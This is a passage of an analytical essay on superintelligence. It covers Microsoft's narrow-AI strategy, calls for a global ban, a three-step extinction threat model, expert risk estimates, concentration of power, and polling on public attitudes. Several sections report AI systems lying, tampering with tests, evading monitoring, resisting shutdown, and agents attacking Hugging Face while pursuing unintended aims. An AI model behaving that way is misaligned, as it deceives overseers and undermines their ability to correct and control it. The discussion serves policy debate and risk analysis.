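The specialised models have been extended to other kinds of work. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes how the company trained a coding model further to work in spreadsheets. By November it had turned a later coding model into an office assistant that helps with Excel formulas, Word documents and Teams conversations. Skills learned for one job often help with another, so developers have an obvious reason to start with a broad model and specialise it afterwards.

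In October Microsoft announced that it had finished the initial training of MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the internal values a model adjusts as it learns. The training used 16,000 chips for 38 days in August and September. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the company tested the model on code, science, mathematics and general questions. Suleyman told employees that it was stronger than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*. Five weeks later he gave its score on OpenAI's test of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI wants to use for its proposed capability limits. Faisal's *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (2026) reports that he then described the two models as only "in the same ballpark".

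MAI-Base-2 does not seem domain-specific. Microsoft can still make specialised products from it, and Suleyman has not broken an exact promise, since he wrote in his essay only that his systems would "tend towards" particular domains. But the company is now building general models and comparing them with those of the rivals whose approach he criticised.

Microsoft's position on autonomy is more consistent, at least on paper. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept correction and shutdown, and forbids them to set their own goals or go beyond their assigned task. The code accepts "compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability" for the sake of safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*. But NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft was not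 yet using the code to train models, and planned to revise it first and apply it from 2027. Microsoft also sells Microsoft Discovery, in which AI agents generate and test scientific hypotheses in a continuous loop. Discovery may well comply with the code, since people deploy the agents, but it is much more autonomous than a system that only answers questions.

In his essay, Suleyman also promised AI that would "support and grow human roles, not take them away". Three months later he predicted that AI would fully automate most tasks in office jobs such as law and accounting within 12 to 18 months, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year*. He was forecasting where the whole industry would go, not announcing a plan for his own products, but the AI he described was the kind he had said the world does not want.

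### Whether narrow systems can compete

Specialised models can sell well without being the best at everything. Microsoft AI says that a model it tuned for the consultancy McKinsey's tasks did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a tenth of the cost. InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026) reports that Microsoft's newest coding model reached 96 per cent of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at a twentieth of the price. Microsoft made both comparisons itself, but businesses that mostly need routine work done have good reason to prefer a cheap specialised model.

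However, these models do roughly what leading general models already do, only more cheaply, and none is a superintelligence in its field. A customer with a very hard problem will still want the strongest model available, and Microsoft itself still sells access to OpenAI's. Limits on autonomy could be more expensive than limits on subject matter, because customers pay for agents to avoid supervising every step. Suleyman admitted to Axios in 2025 that the risk of his approach proving costlier or less efficient was "a difficult one to manage".

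### Which benefits need a general system

Medicine probably needs a lot of breadth but not much autonomy. The hand sanitiser case required knowing how someone desperate for alcohol might behave in a hospital, which a model would not learn from biochemistry alone. But drug development is so slow that human approval adds relatively little delay. Adding three months of human checks on the AI's choices to the seven-year development of the psoriasis pill zasocitinib would have lengthened it by less than 4 per cent. Much the same is true of batteries and power stations, which somebody has to build and test however quickly an AI designs them.

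Ending ageing is a harder case, because nobody knows what kind of research it would take. But narrower medical AI could weaken Bostrom's argument for haste without ending ageing, since any fall in the death rate means fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence.

A collection of narrow tools could make the present economy much richer, but it could not produce the abundance Altman describes. An economy in which robots build more robots and AI does most of the work that people do now requires systems that are both general and autonomous.

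Narrower systems also do little to answer the argument from rivalry. A company that builds only medical AI does not stop another from building a general superintelligence, and better medical AI will not do much to reassure a government that fears China's AI. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster, and says that overcoming this will take "meaningful coordination across companies and governments".

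## The case against building it

Many critics want governments to stop everyone, because a company that limits its own systems cannot keep a rival from going further. They disagree about which work should stop and whether it should ever resume.

### What the opponents oppose

Yudkowsky and Soares want the whole world to stop trying to build superintelligence now, but not for ever. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", a passage Lawfare quotes in a critical review. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, they write that they "do think humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday", after taking the time to understand it far better. They call themselves ardent fans of most technology, and would find it dystopian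 to lock civilisation into the values of the 21st century.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. The only exemption he considered was for AI trained solely on biology problems and never on internet text.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, have drafted the treaty that such a halt would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict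 research on algorithms, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. People could keep using existing models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much computing to train as the limit allows. The halt might last for decades. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

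The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is" both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The institute released it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and it had 71,390 signatures by July 2026.

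The people who signed the Statement do not all want the same thing. Hardin (2026) collected some of their reasons in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio writes about what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". But the actor Stephen Fry sees "simply no need" for superintelligence, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary". If researchers learned how to control superintelligence, this coalition would probably split.

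Others reject the goal altogether. Stop AI, a protest group that blocks the entrances of AI companies, argues that no experiment could show that a superintelligence will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". Roman Yampolskiy, one of the earliest AI safety researchers, also thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, according to The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

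Stop AI's demands go well beyond superintelligence. It wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and eventually to forbid using more than 10^12 operations to train any neural network. An ordinary laptop can perform that many within seconds. The group says it wants to allow specialised tools, but its limit would outlaw AlphaFold.

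Some critics object mainly to the speed. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan that would still lead to superintelligence but would spread its development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", with the United States and China verifying each other's slowdown.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He thinks the Statement would therefore require an official body to build it, giving a group of governments sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. He calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Stop AI starts from much the same premise, that nobody can show a superintelligence to be safe in advance, but draws the opposite conclusion.

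The premise is too strong, because scientists have sometimes had good evidence about a danger before running the experiment. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, gives an example in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. The Statement requires a consensus, which is less than a proof, and a consensus could rest on theory and on tests of weaker systems. But researchers have no such theory for AI, and the Statement doesn't specify how many of them would have to agree.

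### How it could go wrong

The argument that superintelligence would kill us has three main steps, and people who reject it usually reject one of them in particular.

The first step in the argument is that AI will become capable enough to take control from humanity. Many companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at every mental task, and Scher and colleagues expect that once AI can do AI research by itself, it could become far more capable than humans within months or a few years. A system that was better than everyone at hacking, persuasion and military planning could be dangerous even without a body. This step has looked less speculative since AI systems began proving open conjectures and beating human records in AI research.

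Opponents next argue that developers cannot reliably give such a system the aims they intend. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can write a goal directly into those numbers or read one off with confidence. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers their developers tried to prevent, and models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks.

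Some of those failures are stronger evidence than others. A chatbot that can be tricked into explaining how to make a poison has weak safeguards, but it doesn't necessarily have a harmful aim. A model that passes a programming test by tampering with the test is closer to what critics fear, because it has learned to pursue the score instead of the task. A superintelligence with a similarly wrong aim might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect, much as builders destroy an anthill when they clear land.

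The last step in the argument is that humanity would not get a second chance. Engineers made aeroplanes safe partly by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to study a failure that killed everyone. A superintelligence might also resist correction. Browne contrasts it with a nuclear weapon, which is terrible but cannot improve itself, copy itself or refuse to be switched off.

All three steps must be true for the conclusion to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them, but the risk can still be alarming. As an illustration, suppose someone gives the first step an 80 per cent chance, the second 50 per cent if the first is true, and the third 25 per cent if both are. That person doubts most of the argument but still arrives at a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident in all three steps, so they expect disaster "with high probability".

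### How likely experts think it is

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 10 per cent. In 2023, Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent. Amodei has given a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

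These figures are hard to compare. Amodei's is for a catastrophe that some people might survive, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is for the death of everyone within ten years. Some estimates assume that somebody builds superintelligence, and others also include the chance that nobody does. Most of them date from 2023, before the systems that now worry people existed. In the survey of 2,778 researchers mentioned earlier, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates. There are no past superintelligences to check any of these numbers against, and the experts' skill at building AI may not make them good at forecasting what it will do.

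If a large share of the people who know the technology best think the chance of disaster is at least one in ten, treating the danger as negligible would require a very strong argument. Only a minority of them think disaster is nearly certain.

Two people who both put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent can disagree completely about what to do if one is thinking about humanity's survival and the other about the lifespans of people alive now. In Bostrom's running example, a 10 per cent risk is already low enough to launch at once. Scher and colleagues call the same risk unacceptable, and note that nuclear regulators impose strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

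### The evidence of 2026

The most worrying evidence came from the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents pursued an aim their developers had not intended. This supports the second step of the argument. OpenAI also found that more capable models are harder to monitor, and Anthropic warned that its models may notice when they are being tested. Both problems make it harder to discover a bad aim in time.

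But people still had chances to correct their mistakes in 2026. The attack did not kill anyone, and OpenAI was able to pause the training of its most capable models in September. AI systems also do roughly what people ask in the great majority of cases, and they have become much more useful without becoming openly hostile. If training usually produced wildly alien aims, we might have expected more trouble by now.

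This good behaviour is less reassuring than a good safety record would be for a bridge or an aeroplane. We cannot observe whether an AI would take control while it is unable to, and one that wanted to might behave well until it could. Critics who rely on this reply should say what would change their minds, since otherwise they can count both good and bad behaviour as support. The best answer would be a reliable way to read a system's aims from its internal workings. Scher and colleagues describe those workings as effectively opaque, so for now the evidence allows wide disagreement about the second step.

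### The reply that AI is likelier to save us

A writer in the magazine Persuasion, replying to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty, says that "doomers" misdescribe the danger. Miotti co-wrote *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The writer says the argument becomes much more plausible if readers replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". For example, someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but others could use it to design a vaccine against all such viruses. The writer thinks a ban might block tools we need against other threats too, but supports government testing and approval of powerful systems.

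The article then disputes three assumptions. It says intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, so it makes little sense to say machines will exceed ours. It compares self-improving AI to the programming tools that have translated instructions into computer code since the 1950s, and adds that nearly all improvement eventually levels off. It also dismisses as preposterous the idea that an AI would form its own goals and decide to exterminate us.

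None of this weakens the risk argument much. A system that could break into any computer and outplan any general would be dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent. Translation tools carry out a programmer's idea, while Recursive's system comes up with research ideas and tests them itself. Improvement will probably level off, but nobody knows whether that will happen just above human ability or far beyond it. As for goals, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to hate anyone to do it. The writer also says people can now follow a chatbot's reasoning by clicking on its "thinking" indicator, but OpenAI's experience suggests this is becoming less reliable as models improve.

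The article's better point is that a ban can also lead to deaths, such as those in a pandemic that superintelligence would have prevented. But the vaccine example does not show that we need superintelligence. Yudkowsky was willing to consider exempting AI for biology, and most people who signed the Statement want better medical tools. The comparison between virus and vaccine also leaves out how differently the two spread. An attacker has to release a virus only once, while defenders have to detect it, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them. The calculation based on Binder's model showed that other dangers would have to be very large to justify launching soon.

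### Who would command it

If alignment works and a superintelligence does exactly what its owner wants, the danger is what the owner might do with it. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought in which whoever gets superintelligence first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to defeat every rival while suffering few losses. Its AI could invent weapons or disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they fired. The owner might then use threats or force to shut down all other AI programmes and keep its power permanently.

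Better alignment increases the risk that someone will use superintelligent AI to seize power, because a perfectly obedient AI would never refuse a dictator's orders. Developers could give the AI firm rules against helping anyone seize power, but then they would be deciding what counts as seizing it, and a government might force them to remove the rules.

Even without a coup, most people could lose much of their influence. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives citizens bargaining power. If machines did all of this better, people would still have their votes and property, but the machines' owners would have little practical reason to respect either. Amadori and colleagues note that some forecasters expect humans to take part in such an economy only as consumers and owners of capital.

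Altman and Zuckerberg both propose to answer this by giving everyone access to superintelligence. That would help if each person's AI had similar resources. An assistant on someone's phone would offer little protection against a company with a million times as much computing power. Wide access to a system that can design viruses also brings back the danger that central control was supposed to prevent.

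A ban would also concentrate power. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, an executive council, initially just the United States and China, would decide which training runs were allowed anywhere in the world. They admit this creates some authoritarian risk but think it is smaller than the risk on the present path. They are probably right, because inspectors who control chips have far less power than somebody who commands a superintelligence, but the risk is still a reason to limit the inspectors' power.

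### Judgment and purpose

In *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, Kim Dae-shik, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, worries about people who get what they asked for. He points out that a car is faster than our legs but we still choose where to go, whereas a superintelligence could take over the choosing. He imagines people waiting outside data centres as the ancient Greeks waited for the oracle at Delphi. They would have to take medicine prescribed through calculations beyond human understanding. Kim compares them to pets, since nobody explains a vet's prescription to a dog.

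We already follow a lot of advice that we cannot check. Few passengers could say whether a pilot has chosen a safe route, but other people can check the pilot. There might be nobody who could check a superintelligence. Some of its answers could still be checked, since a computer can verify a proof that no mathematician understands, and doctors can see whether patients recover. Kim's fear is most convincing for advice about how to run a country or bring up a child, which has no similar test because people disagree about what a good result would be.

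Pope Leo XIV has put human responsibility at the centre of his teaching on AI. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which an earlier Pope Leo addressed the treatment of workers in the industrial age. In October Catholic World News reported that he had told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. This position does not depend on machines making mistakes, because somebody would still have to answer for a criminal sentence even if an AI sentenced more fairly than any judge. Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI, signed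 the Statement on Superintelligence, but that does not commit the Pope to a prohibition.

Human oversight may become a formality. If the AI is right far more often than its overseers, they will probably make things worse for someone each time they overrule it. Keeping humans in charge could then mean accepting worse results so that we can decide for ourselves. Many people would accept that in politics, but fewer would accept it in surgery.

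Kim also asks what purpose people would have if machines solved everything. Stop AI makes the more immediate complaint that people who enjoy their work would lose it. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom takes the problem further than most critics. He treats the loss of our jobs as the shallow part, because people could spend the time on their families, gardens or health. With mature technology, however, a pill might keep us fitter than exercise and a machine might look after our children better than we could, so hardly anything we did would be necessary.

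Bostrom answers that several things would remain. People could enjoy life far more than they do now, and fill it with beauty and understanding as well as pleasure. They could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole under rules that make it difficult. A machine that dropped the ball in wouldn't help them, because the goal includes doing it themselves. Finally, some purposes come from our ties to other people and to traditions, such as going to a wedding because a friend wants you there, and a robot could not do that for you even if it were more charming.

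This is a good reply to the claim that life would be empty. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, and people still love playing it. But a whole life of such purposes might not satisfy those who most want to be needed, such as a doctor who has spent thirty years saving patients. In Bostrom's account, friends and families would still need one another, but patients would no longer need that doctor to keep them alive.

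Only people who have meaningful work would suffer this loss. Someone who spends twelve hours a day in a sweatshop might gladly exchange that work for leisure. It would also be strange to let children die of leukaemia so that doctors could go on feeling useful. The objection from purpose is therefore a weak reason to forbid superintelligence, but it is a reason to develop it slowly enough for people to find other ways to live.

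### Whether intelligence is good for survival

All these objections assume that intelligence itself is valuable. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that we do not know this. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, and the bacteria that first filled the air with oxygen for billions. Neither has general intelligence, the ability to reason flexibly about almost any problem. Humans have had it for perhaps 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves.

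Klotz draws on three kinds of evidence. Larger brains seem to help individual birds survive, but a 2016 study found that mammal species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have fewer young and take longer to raise them. Intelligence did not protect animals from mass extinctions either. When an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs, it helped to be small, eat almost anything and live in a burrow, and mammals' brains grew only afterwards. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming, but only 10,000 more to invent nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks such dangers come with intelligence, because the understanding a species needs to cure diseases also lets it create them.

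If Klotz is right, alignment would not remove the danger, because even an AI that shared our aims could change the world faster than it could foresee the consequences. He also thinks we might owe conscious AIs what parents owe children, and that we could wrong them by giving them a trait that tends to destroy whoever has it. He concludes that those who want to build general intelligence should bear the burden of proving that the risks are manageable, though he does not call for a ban.

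Klotz admits several weaknesses in the argument. We see the simple organisms that survived but not the many that died out. Three hundred thousand years is too short a time for either pessimists or optimists to judge intelligence by. Humans can also pass on what they learn about avoiding disasters, and artificial minds may differ from biological ones in ways that matter.

A more serious problem is that Klotz compares one species, ours, with the horseshoe crabs, a whole group of related species that are mostly long extinct. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so it is too early to judge how well ours has done. If we compare lineages instead, ours is as old as any other alive today, because our ancestors were already swimming when the first horseshoe crabs appeared.

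Traits other than intelligence have also let organisms endanger themselves. The oxygen those ancient bacteria released was poisonous to much of the life around them, and many scientists think it helped cause a global ice age. The mass extinctions did not test general intelligence, because no animal alive then had it. A burrow helps after an asteroid strike, but only a species with telescopes and rockets could prevent the strike. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection and replies that we invent dangers faster than protections. That may be true, but his evidence comes from one species over about a century.

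The risk argument is a simpler basis than this biology for demanding that builders prove their case, since someone who may cause an irreversible disaster ought to show that they won't. But that puts the burden on builders only if not building is reasonably safe. Bostrom argues that it isn't, comparing building superintelligence to surgery on a patient who is already dying. To answer him, critics have to estimate how many people would die during a delay and how much safer the delay would make the launch, and the biological evidence doesn't help with either estimate.

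## Whether people want superintelligence

Many critics also argue that most people do not want superintelligence. Polls in the United States support a more limited claim, that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, and that most oppose building superintelligence under current conditions. In the most detailed poll, only three in ten said that nobody should ever build it. There is much less evidence from other countries.

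### Where the 64 per cent comes from

The best-known figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

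Thirty per cent then said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that another 34 per cent wanted it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. The firm classed 16 per cent as ambiguous. The remaining supporters, also 16 per cent, wanted it developed through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 per cent chose "as quickly as possible".

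The 64 per cent therefore combines two groups who disagree about whether superhuman AI should ever be built. At least half of the respondents would accept it in some circumstances, since 34 per cent would accept it once it was safe and 16 per cent sooner. Roussel and colleagues write that 64 per cent want no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, which leaves out that nearly half of that 64 per cent said "never".

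Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, who stretched the results further by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100. That counts everyone who was unsure, and the roughly 11 per cent who were happy with normal business processes, as opponents of a race.

Roussel and colleagues also say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 corroborates the figure, but it doesn't. In that poll, 61 per cent of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Someone can believe that and still want to build superintelligence, as several heads of AI companies do. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 is closer in time, but the questions described in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) are about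 regulation, jobs and control, not superintelligence.

Two other polls give better support. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 per cent of 1,509 adults favoured a pause, until stronger regulations were in place, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 16 per cent opposed it. Respondents were first told that "some experts" had proposed the pause and were given no argument against it, which may have raised support a little. Two years earlier, 63 per cent of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

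### Opposing it, delaying it and regulating it

Several newer American polls asked related questions in 2026. The AI Policy Institute published one in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The others date from September, when Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown were in the news. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey for Politico, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers one by the progressive firm Data for Progress. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a second survey by Bryson Gillette.

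| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Politico, reported by The Blaze | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
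| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too quickly, about 25% at the right pace, 8% too slowly |
| Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |

Bryson Gillette's new question is the most direct, but it doesn't separate people who reject superintelligence permanently from people who would welcome it in twenty years. The Data for Progress question combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so some of the 68 per cent may have wanted only the pause. The bill also defines superintelligent programs partly by their ability to resist being shut down, which few people would want a program to have.

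In the Politico poll the same month, support for a pause was 20 points lower. Part of the gap probably comes from the more than a fifth of respondents who said they did not know. Data for Progress also described a bill that would set rules and then let development resume, which may sound more reasonable than a pause with no stated purpose.

The best evidence on how wording affects answers comes from an AI Policy Institute poll that asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. Support for the ban therefore fell by two-thirds when voters had a milder alternative. The standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, which made them sound as safe as a ban.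 Yudkowsky and Soares would say that no such guardrails exist for superintelligence, and voters who agreed might well have chosen the ban.

Two differences between the questions may explain why only 21 per cent chose the ban when 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The ban would have applied to anything beyond today's AI, which for all most voters know could be well short of superintelligence. Agreeing with the single statement was also easier, because people didn't have to say what they would give up to prevent such AI from being built.

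Regulation is the most popular of the three positions. In the same survey, 78 per cent favoured standards and 8 per cent favoured no regulation, and 73 per cent of Bryson Gillette's 2025 sample supported slow, heavily regulated development. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, including 61 per cent of Republicans. Slowing down is nearly as popular, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few Americans wanted to stop altogether.

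The wish for a slower pace does not seem to be a brief reaction to the news. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure for late September was almost the same, although the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation happened in between. Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did, so the two results are not perfectly comparable.

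### When the question names benefits, risks or China

Majorities accept arguments both for and against building superintelligence when they hear them one at a time. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 67 per cent thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. A campaigner for either side could therefore cite majority support by quoting only one of these figures.

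Medicine is the most popular benefit, but fewer people support Bostrom's version of it. Eighty-three per cent said curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, which the poll defined as AI about as good as skilled professionals. Only 58 per cent said the same about superhuman AI "ending disease, aging, and death", and 22 per cent called it a bad reason. The two questions differed in both the kind of AI and the benefit, so we can't tell which difference lowered support. Some people may distrust superhuman AI, and others may not want to end ageing.

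The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found a similar contrast in a survey from February and March. Fifty-seven per cent of Americans expected AI to be good for medical research, but only 17 per cent expected it to be good for the country over the next ten years. These people want the cures without much of what else AI might bring, and supporters of narrower systems promise roughly that.

Most people still favor caution when pollsters raise rivalry with China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred to move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll worded the argument that America should get there before China in five ways, and a majority rejected it each time. The wording of the Fox question slightly favored the careful option, because almost nobody wants to be careless.

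Americans care about competing with China when they don't have to trade it against safety, but it is not their main concern. Most of those in the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and 59 per cent of Bryson Gillette's sample called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), about four in ten said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important.

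Many people want AI to slow down and also want the United States to stay ahead of China. They can have both if the American lead is large enough for the country to slow down alone and remain ahead, or if China slows down too. A mutual slowdown is therefore the natural policy for them. Polls about a pause by American companies alone may understate support for a shared one.

### China, India and Europe

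More than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans, according to Stanford University figures in Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus*. The South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026) reports a University College London survey in which fewer than one in ten people in China worried that AI would reduce job openings.

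These are opinions of AI in general. Somebody can like AI translation and delivery robots without wanting machines that outthink every human. People may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Asterisk points out that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and that their optimism can be hard to tell from fear. A worker who rushes to learn AI for fear of losing her job looks enthusiastic about it.

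An older survey addressed the question more directly. After the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI training in 2023, a Beijing research group asked a Chinese sample about the proposal. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, 27.4 per cent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65 per cent supported pausing all large AI. In a comparable American survey, 51 per cent supported a pause. The Jamestown Foundation's own survey of students at elite Chinese universities also found less support for a pause than American polls had.

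China's public debate includes the case for caution. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the heading "Better slow than sorry". One researcher's view is little evidence of what the public thinks, but its appearance in state media suggests that Chinese people can express doubts about superintelligence openly.

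The available surveys of India and Europe cover many countries, but they can't replace a direct question about superintelligence. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries for Google in autumn 2025, including India, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. The survey was online, so it left out the many Indians who rarely or never use the internet. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers six European countries as well as China, Taiwan and the United States. Its subject is military AI, and a German who opposes machines that choose whom to kill might still want one that cures cancer.

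### What AI researchers want

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found no consensus on whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. Its better-known results are estimates of risk, which don't measure what the researchers wanted to happen.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* compares researchers with the public more directly, although it concerns AI that can feel. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). On average, the public leaned towards governments discouraging such AI (0.30), while researchers leaned against this (−0.53). Researchers also leaned against governments encouraging it (−0.22).

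In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 52 per cent of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group the firm listed. At least as many of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. When people can approve of every option in a poll, their support for one doesn't necessarily mean they prefer it to the others.

Comparing experts with the public is difficult, even in studies designed to do so. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed both groups, but only in English, and most respondents were Europeans in their late twenties to mid-forties. Thirty per cent of the respondents it counted as the public worked in technology outside AI.

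### What a billion users show

More than a billion people use AI, which is evidence that they find it valuable. If people disliked the whole direction of the technology, one might expect more of them to avoid it, but fewer Americans are doing so. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and the share who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 per cent.

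But opinions of AI got worse as use increased. Gallup (2026) found that both familiarity with AI and negative views of it had risen in every age group. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent in about a year.

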